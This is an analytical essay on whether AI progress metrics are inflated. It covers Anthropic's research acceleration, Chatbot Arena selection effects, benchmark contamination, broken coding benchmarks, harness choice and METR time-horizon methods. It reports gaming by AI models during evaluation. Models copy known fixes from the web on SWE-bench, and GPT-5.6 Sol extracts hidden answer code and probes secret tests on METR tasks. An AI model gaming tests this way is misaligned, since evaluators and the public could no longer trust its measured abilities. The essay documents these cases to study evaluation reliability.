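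A factor of two matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy's threshold is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI could plausibly be the cause. In the documents for its listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. A company interested only in its share price would have had reasons both to advertise the acceleration and to play it down, so the listing alone doesn't show whether the published numbers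 might be too high or too low.

### How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, calculates how much faster algorithmic progress would have to be. If algorithms supplied 60% of earlier progress and training compute 40%, doubling the total without faster growth in training compute requires the algorithmic part to rise from 60 to 160, or about 2.7 times. Cotra puts this factor at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimates are uncertain.

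If researchers' work and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the amount of work, so two to three times as much progress requires four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Ten is close to the 12 that employees reported, but this agreement is weak support because METR has little trust in those polls. *My picture of the present in AI* had used similar reasoning to reach a much lower estimate, in which engineers worked 1.6 times as fast and overall progress was only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast.

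Cotra's calculation assumes that Anthropic didn't also speed up its spending on experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the computing power that Anthropic uses for research. Once AI can write the code for ten experiments in the time that one used to take, a company has a strong reason to buy the chips to run them. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

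software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

To double the rate of progress on its own, AI would have to multiply research labour by 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. If Anthropic increased its research compute in step with labour, doubling both would be enough, and based on the exponents, 55% of the credit would go to AI and 45% to the extra compute. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for everything else.

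Tadepalli assumes that each extra unit of computing power costs the same however much a company buys. If the price instead rises steeply with the amount bought, Anthropic would have bought less, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. Tadepalli calculates that this share returns to 80% only if the price of additional computing power rises about 2.5-fold each time the amount bought doubles. Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips to research, but for this to have the same effect, it would have to have made less than a third of the ideal shift after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe.

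Figures for Anthropic's research compute aren't public, so the argument rests on what the company had reason to do. Some of the interviews support it. One researcher told METR that code was no longer a limit, leaving only ideas and computing power. METR also found no significant shortage of computing power for experiments over the next 12 months, as one would expect if Anthropic were buying enough. But that finding doesn't show how much computing power Anthropic had already added.

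Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, relays a broader version of the objection. Critics including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind complained that the redacted study lacked empirical rigour, or observed that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing faster than its models' capabilities. These critics work for Anthropic's competitors. Total spending also includes the chips that serve customers, so it is a poor measure of what went into research. But they are right that METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out a role for other spending.

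Part of the disagreement is about how to divide credit between causes. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the speedup nor the extra compute. By that reasoning, AI caused the whole 80%. Someone worried about a funding slump would instead consider what happens if the AI assistance stays but the extra chips are gone. In the example where both inputs doubled, progress in algorithms would then fall from twice its old rate to 2^0.55, or about 1.5 times. The AI assistants also need chips to run, so a severe slump could reduce their contribution too.

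For the same reason, investment would still matter if AI systems took over most of the research. Economists ask how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If this return to effort is above one, each improvement in AI researchers leads to a larger one and progress accelerates without further help, while below one the effect fades. But under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the number of AI researchers on a fixed supply of chips adds only 0.55 of a doubling in research effort. The return to effort would have to be above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to sustain itself without more computing power.

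Naam estimated in September, before METR's study appeared, that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. METR's results may mean the loop is stronger than he thought, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. But a doubling in speed over one year, during which Anthropic may also have greatly increased its research compute, doesn't show that progress could continue on a fixed budget.

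## Can commercial competition inflate test scores?

Investment can fund real progress, but competition for it also gives AI companies a reason to inflate their models' scores. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) points out that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by the scores on one leaderboard. Researchers have documented several ways for scores to rise without a matching rise in ability. Fewer have checked whether the inflation is growing, as it would have to in order to change the slope of a trend.

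### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce scores that work like the Elo ratings of chess programs.

Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the Arena let a few companies test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. By their count, Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, while Google tested ten and the start-up Reka tested one.

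Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. Each score comes from a limited number of votes, so chance pushes some scores above their true value and others below it. The standard error is the typical size of these errors. The table shows how far the highest score exceeds the true score on average when all versions are equally good.

| Versions tested | Excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess in Arena points, if the standard error is 11 |
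|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 270 | 2.8 | 31 |

With 27 versions, Meta could therefore expect its best score to be about two standard errors too high. A model with a 22-point advantage wins 53% of the time instead of 50%. That is a small difference in quality, but it can move the model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model from Cohere, an AI developer that employs several of them. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with standard errors of about 11 points each, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores are within the expected statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that can hide the lower score can still get a higher published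 score from noise alone.

The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues report in one passage that testing ten versions added about 100 points in their simulations, and in another that testing 20 added about 50. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate. With 3,000 votes per version, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best score among 50 equally good versions would be about 14 points too high. For ten versions to produce a 100-point gain, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, and most of that would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked them.

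LMArena also argues that helping a company find its best version is good. That is fair if the company then releases the version it tested. But in April 2025 Meta took second place with an experimental Llama 4 model tuned for conversation, and the public release later ranked 32nd.

Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. LMArena said it would allow multiple versions, but if a company had tested more than ten at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 votes after its release. New votes reduce the part of a score that is due to luck. If a score is 22 points too high after 1,000 private votes, another 2,000 unbiased votes reduce the expected error to about 7 points.

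Private trials are unlikely to produce a lasting trend, because each additional trial adds less than the one before. A company that tested 270 versions instead of 27 would gain only about nine more points, and it would need well over 2,000 versions to gain nearly as much again.

### Training towards a test

Companies also collect data through private versions, since those that run their own models see the prompts that Arena users send them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. To test the effect of such data, they trained versions of a model on the same amount of material but varied how much of it came from the Arena. Raising the Arena's share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but barely improved performance on other tasks.

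LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much human voters would have preferred the trained model. But score inflation should produce a large gain on one test and little gain elsewhere, which is the pattern here.

A developer can influence a test's result more easily when the test has few tasks at the relevant difficulty. On METR's original tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of those that take people one to two hours and none of those that take two to four hours. The longer group had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. The model's 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Its developer could have raised that figure by training the model harder on cybersecurity, without improving its other work.

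METR's original suite has 14 tasks of one to four hours, a range that covers two doublings, so there are seven tasks per doubling. By a simplified calculation, passing one more of them raises a model's horizon by about a seventh of a doubling, or 10%. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that is about a month of progress.

To make a seven-month doubling time look like four months, a developer would have to inflate the measured horizon 2.4-fold each year, which would take roughly nine extra tasks in this range. That is feasible for one year, but the next year the best models would be attempting longer tasks, and the developer would have to do the same with those. METR's larger suite makes this harder but still has few very long tasks. Nobody has shown that a developer deliberately trained towards METR's tasks. Training that makes a model better at cybersecurity contests does improve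 its cybersecurity skills, but it would be a mistake to treat the longer horizon as evidence of progress in everything else.

### Leaked questions

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which often includes published tests and their answers. The effect of this test leakage depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a model can solve a share T of the questions by itself and has memorised the answers to a random share L. Its score is then

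score = T + L × (1 − T)

Memorised answers help only on questions that a model would otherwise get wrong, so they raise weaker models' scores more. If a model has memorised the answers to a random 20% of the questions, its score rises from 50% to 60% if it could honestly solve half the test, and from 95% to 96% if it could honestly solve 95% of it.

Researchers can check for leakage by writing new questions of the same difficulty as those in an old test. A model that has learned the skill should do equally well on both sets, while one that has memorised answers should do worse on the new set. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI.

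Much of the work went into matching the difficulty of the new problems to that of GSM8k. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 new ones. Others tried to spot the one new problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-2 and another early model that couldn't have seen GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

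The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. But even Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with a 6% drop, solved over half of the new problems. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those models had also been trained on GSM8k problems but were good enough at arithmetic not to rely on memorisation, which is what the formula would predict.

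Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' scores on original and reworded questions from four well-known benchmarks. Rewording can make a question harder for every model, so they subtracted an uncontaminated model's drop in score. They checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. They found an average inflation of 18.7 percentage points in one such group, and none in models trained only on the legitimate practice questions.

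They then ranked 47 public models on the original questions and again on the reworded ones. The rank correlation was 0.997, where 1 means identical order, and no model moved by more than three places. According to their simulation, leakage would noticeably change the ranking only if it gave half the models an advantage of about 16 points on half the questions.

This is reassuring for anyone choosing between those models, but less so for anyone measuring a trend. Suppose leakage added 2 points to the score of every model released in one year and 12 points to the score of every model released three years later. Models from the same year would keep their order, but 10 points of the apparent progress between the two years would be false. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that the apparent rate of progress can diverge from the real one. Xiao and Cheng can't rule out such a divergence because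 they used open models from about 2023 and 2024, including the Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 families.

Leading models of 2026 have probably memorized some questions from older benchmarks. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tests for this by hiding parts of questions that a model couldn't work out from the rest and asking the model to fill them in. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly written ones. The test doesn't measure how many points memorization adds to their scores, or whether earlier models had memorized fewer questions.

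### Two faulty coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix 500 real bugs from public software projects without seeing the tests that check the repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

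Most of these faults lower scores. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and rejected correct repairs that lacked them. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for unrequested features. A model that failed all 82 faulty problems and solved every other one would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so progress appeared to be stalling partly because scores had little room left to rise.

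Leakage has the opposite effect, because a model that has memorized the original repair can also reproduce the arbitrary details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning showed that it had memorized a parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to test what three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of some problems.

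Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points. The best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, so leakage could in principle account for all of the recent gain. But OpenAI didn't report how many of the 31 problems earlier models had solved, so we can't tell whether the inflation was growing.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose public set has 731 longer tasks. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Reviewers working with AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. Some of these tasks had overly strict tests or vague or misleading instructions. Others had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

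The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score means passing about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 to be sound. If they were right, the best model would have passed at least 105 broken tasks. They listed lax tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the passes would have been on tasks with some other fault. A model could pass those by guessing what the tests wanted, remembering the original fix or looking it up.

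### Looking up the answers

Models often look up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and concluded that 63% of its successes came from finding the known fix, usually on the public web.

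Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool with its own AI model, Composer 2.5. He reran several models in a stricter harness that hid each project's history and blocked most internet access. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor promotes its own benchmark as an alternative, so it has an interest in showing that SWE-bench Pro is unreliable. But it also published a bigger drop for its own model than for any other. The table gives results from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual.

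| Model, at its highest listed setting | Standard harness | Strict harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

Here the inflation grew enough to change a trend. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the score rose by 14.8 points in the standard harness but only 6.0 points in the strict one, so about 60% of the apparent improvement disappeared. This estimate may be somewhat high, because blocking the internet also removes documentation that a programmer could legitimately read. The growth appears across only three releases from one developer, and OpenAI's models show no such growth. Jain also found that models cheated more often when he told them to keep working without stopping, so the gap partly depends on the prompt.

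Competition can inflate test scores even when no one is dishonest. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks, and unless the developer notices, a model earns the same reward for exploiting a loophole as for solving the task. NIST, the US standards agency, warns evaluators that models are getting better at solving problems in general and may also have learned to exploit loopholes in training.

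METR (2026) reports that in June 2026 it caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests checked. The model's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts.

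| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest and highest estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart. If horizons double every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for something other than the skill being tested. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

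Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* observes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out months earlier. Under METR's usual rule, then, more cheating makes progress look slower if METR catches it and faster if reviewers miss it. METR can't tell whether cheating has steepened its trend, because it would need to know how the number of missed cases has changed, and by definition it doesn't have that number.

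### Choosing the harness

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model learns to win unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in one harness and 99.9% on the same games in another.

The Provider Adapter harness differs from ARC Prize's Standard harness mostly in what information the model keeps between moves. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning, and compresses the history when it gets too long. This memory affected scores more than thinking time did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

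OpenAI had complained about the original harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that its products use these settings, so a test without them underrates the performance customers get.

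That is a good reason to use the higher score to describe the product. ARC Prize, however, aims to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. It now plans to publish both scores with clear labels.

Progress looks too fast when someone compares an old model in one harness with a new model in the other. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits making this mistake itself. That comparison shows a gain of 92 points, but with both models in the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points, which is 40% smaller though still very large for successive models.

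Harnesses can also improve from year to year, which contributes to the trend in scores even if every comparison uses the best harness available. Whether that counts as inflation depends on the question. Customers benefit from a better harness, but a researcher measuring how much the model itself has improved has to keep the harness fixed.

### Paying for the test

Epoch AI published its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, when the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known.

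In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open about its partnership with OpenAI. He said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

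The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had misused the problems, because the public version differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch AI had since changed the set of problems. But the undisclosed funding and OpenAI's access to the answers gave outsiders little reason to assume that the company had acted properly.

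As a remedy, Epoch AI withheld some of the problems from OpenAI. If OpenAI's models did much better on the problems the company owned than on equally hard ones it had never seen, that would be evidence of training on the test. If the gap also widened with each new model, progress would look faster than it was. A constant gap would mostly distort comparisons between OpenAI and its rivals, which is a serious problem for investors choosing between companies but a smaller one for researchers measuring how fast the field is progressing.

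A developer can also gain control over an evaluation by providing access to the model rather than funding. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. METR says the staff checked only for confidential information and that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

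## Can selection and reporting make a trend look steeper?

Accurate scores can still give a misleading picture of how fast AI is improving. Evaluators choose which tasks to test, developers choose which results to announce, and whoever draws a chart chooses its scale and starting date. METR has published enough data to estimate how much several of these choices affect its time-horizon chart.

### Which results developers announce

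Developers tend to stop mentioning a benchmark once it is saturated. Lee gives the example of MMLU, on which OpenAI's score rose only from 88.7% with GPT-4o in 2024 to 90.2% with GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores, presumably because the scores no longer rise. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that MMLU's lead author helped write, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

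It is reasonable to drop a saturated test, but announcements then mostly feature tests on which scores are rising quickly. Suppose models' ability rises by one unit a year, and scores follow the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses, with a discrimination of 1. As ability goes from two units below a benchmark's difficulty to three units above it, the yearly scores are 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Someone who sees only the results between 27% and 73% sees a gain of 23 points every year and misses the later slowdown to 7 points, although ability rises at the same rate throughout.

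Switching tests can also hide a slowdown. If progress falls from one unit a year to half a unit, the score on this benchmark rises only from 50% to 62%. On a benchmark of equal difficulty that separates models twice as sharply, the score rises from 50% to 73%. A developer that switches to the second benchmark can therefore announce the same 23-point gain as the year before.

A developer can also run many tests and announce the best results. Suppose a new model gains an average of 3 points across 20 benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer announces only the better half of the results, the average announced gain is about 7 points. Over five such releases, the announced gains would add up to about 35 points, while the gains across all 20 benchmarks would add up to 15.

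In 2021, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google showed that the choice of tasks can change which method appears best, a related problem they called "the benchmark lottery." Their result concerns rankings rather than trends, and in Lee's example, companies dropped a test that had stopped being useful rather than hiding bad results. Neither measures how much selective reporting has exaggerated the pace of AI progress.

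METR avoids most of this problem by running its own tasks on each model it tests, but it doesn't test every model. In August it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 on its measurements page among the recent models without a time horizon, and gave limited capacity as a reason for such gaps. A missing model can't raise the line of best scores, but it can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump when METR tests a later model.

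### Tasks that a program can mark

A single METR evaluation involves about a thousand runs, so paying experts to mark each one would be slow and expensive. METR's tasks therefore need answers that a program can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones in real work, even within computer science.

METR has found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it as pass or fail. If that gap stays constant, it affects only the level of the trend, not its slope. But developers can train models most easily on tasks that a program can score, so the gap could widen. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months on those tasks and every eight months on tasks that need human judgement. Even if the two horizons start equal, the first will be eight times the second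 after two years, and a chart of only program-scored tasks would not show the difference.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues begins to address this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results show that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. Establishing whether their judgement is also improving more slowly would require giving the same tasks to several generations of models.

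### Choosing a scale

METR published a 50% time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026, and its corrected figure for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours. On a linear scale, this increase is larger than all previous gains in time horizon combined, but on a logarithmic scale it is about 8% of the rise since GPT-2, or 1.2 of 14 doublings.

Linear growth bends downwards on a logarithmic scale, so a reader commenting on an essay by Marcus was wrong to complain that METR's logarithmic scale makes linear progress look exponential. The alarming upward curve appears on an ordinary scale.

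Nobody has a unit of AI capability, so it is hard to say which scale is right. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but a test can show only that one model is better than another, not that two improvements are the same size. If three models released a year apart have abilities of 1, 2 and 3, progress looks steady. Squaring the numbers gives 1, 4 and 9, which keeps the models in the same order but makes progress appear to accelerate. Taking logarithms gives 0, 0.7 and 1.1, which makes progress appear to slow down.

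This may explain how the time horizon can grow exponentially while the ECI rises in a straight line. Suppose the time t that a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty d:

t = c × e^(k × d)

Here c and k are constants. A model has a 50% chance on tasks whose difficulty equals its ability θ, so its time horizon is

h = c × e^(k × θ)

If ability θ rises by the same amount every year, the horizon h doubles at regular intervals. The exponential growth in h would then come from how the time people need increases with task difficulty, while the models improve steadily.

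The ECI's equal steps also depend on Epoch AI's assumption that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Hours at least have a meaning outside the test, since employers pay for work by the hour. But a claim that AI is improving "twice as fast" always depends on the scale, unlike a claim that a new model completes tasks its predecessor failed.

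### The people behind the human times

The most detailed criticism of METR's human times is by Nathan Witkin, published in Transformer in January. METR recruited its human workers mainly through its staff's professional networks. For the 97 HCAST tasks in the original suite, it used 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Witkin considers this sample far too small and biased to show how long software engineers in general would take.

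He also objects that METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, so slower workers earned more. METR tried to offset this with two bonuses. Everyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time spent on it, and the fastest person also received their full rate multiplied by that average. For someone paid $75 an hour on a task that took four hours on average, an extra hour of work earned $75, while finishing first earned a $300 bonus. This gave people a reason to work quickly, but a much weaker one if they had no hope of finishing first.

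A small experiment by METR provides better evidence that its times are too long. In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, tuesdaybornwhale points out that when METR gave outside engineers problems from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. Measured against the maintainers' times, models' horizons would be 2.3 to 4.2 doublings shorter. With a seven-month doubling time, models would reach any given threshold about 16 to 29 months later.

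Another choice has the opposite effect. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's January note on the time horizon's limitations, explains that METR ignored failed human attempts when estimating task lengths because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if someone works on a task for six hours without finishing, the task probably takes more than six hours. Counting such attempts would raise the estimated task lengths, and therefore the models' horizons.

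These choices mainly affect the level of the trend, but they would change its slope if the error grew with the length of the task. For example, knowing a project well might save an expert half the time on a one-hour task but 90% of the time on a week-long one. As models moved on to longer tasks, METR's chart would overstate how quickly they were catching up with experts.

Witkin also criticises the tasks as unrealistic. They involve no other people or AI agents, they seldom penalise a single mistake, and their surroundings rarely change except through the model's actions. Kwa and colleagues at METR acknowledged this and used 16 factors to score how "messy" each longer task was. No model passed more than 30% of the messier half. But they also found that success rates were rising at a similar pace on the messier and tidier tasks, so messiness too seems to affect the level of the trend more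 than its slope.

METR's defenders point out that other benchmarks show similar trends. In a reply to readers, Witkin answers that those benchmarks have the same faults. Many rely on guesses about how long their tasks take people, so their agreement with METR supports its trend less than it seems to.

Some of these weaknesses come from METR's budget. In the discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, Kwa, a METR researcher, says that the team made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. Kwa thinks the number of tasks is still acceptable but is increasingly worried about it now that models can complete most of them.

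### How two revisions changed the slope

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. This made the trend steeper, although the models had not changed. The table gives the doubling times METR reported.

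| Models included | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long trend hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old horizons for the three earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. The new suite may be better overall, as METR believes, but the revision shows that a reasonable change of tasks can shorten a recent doubling time by about a fifth.

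About two thirds of the increase in the revised growth rate comes from leaving out models from before 2024, and the other third comes from changing the tasks. The rate is 1.9 doublings a year for all models since 2019 on the original tasks, and 4.1 for models since 2024 on the new ones. Many readers took the revision as news that AI had sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, summarised it as growth of about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024.

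A later starting date is justified if progress really accelerated in 2024. The post acknowledged that METR's choice of tasks might explain the apparent acceleration, but noted that the ECI also rose faster that year. The two measures could still share an error, because both relied increasingly on mathematics and coding tests, which especially suit the reasoning models that arrived in 2024.

The second revision corrected a mistake in METR's fitting procedure, which had included regularisation, a statistical technique that here penalised steep curves. As METR (2026) explains, this made every model's curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and gives the model a longer horizon. For a weak model, which fails most of the tasks, a flatter curve gives a shorter horizon. The mistake therefore lowered the early part of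 the trend and raised the recent part, making the slope too steep.

The March correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. If the horizon had appeared to double six times in two years, a correction of that size would lengthen the doubling time only from 4 months to about 4.2 months.

### A horizon of 5 to 66 hours

The latest points on the chart have become very uncertain. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the original estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

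The interval is so wide because no task in the suite took longer than about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. A model has to fail enough long tasks for METR to estimate where its success rate drops below half. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Longer tasks are expensive to add, since at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

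METR also tested how much the result for Opus 4.6 depended on its methods.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate after the March correction | 12 hours | |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours | −25% |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | −36% |
| Use only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes | −40% |
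| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes | −55% |

Counterintuitively, giving a model extra successes can lower its horizon. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, although METR's curve gives a strong model almost no chance of doing so. Fitting those failures requires a flatter curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

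A few machine-learning problems from RE-Bench account for most of the effect of leaving out the public tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR thinks the high scores are probably legitimate, and that the fall when the public tasks are left out shows how much the result depends on a handful of tasks.

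METR adjusted for errors in the human times because the tasks that appear longest are more likely to be ones whose length it overestimated, just as the highest scorers on an exam are more likely to have been lucky. These errors can be large. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within about four times the true length. It calculated the adjustment by adding further random errors to the data, seeing how the horizon changed, and extrapolating backwards. It warns that the result is very uncertain.

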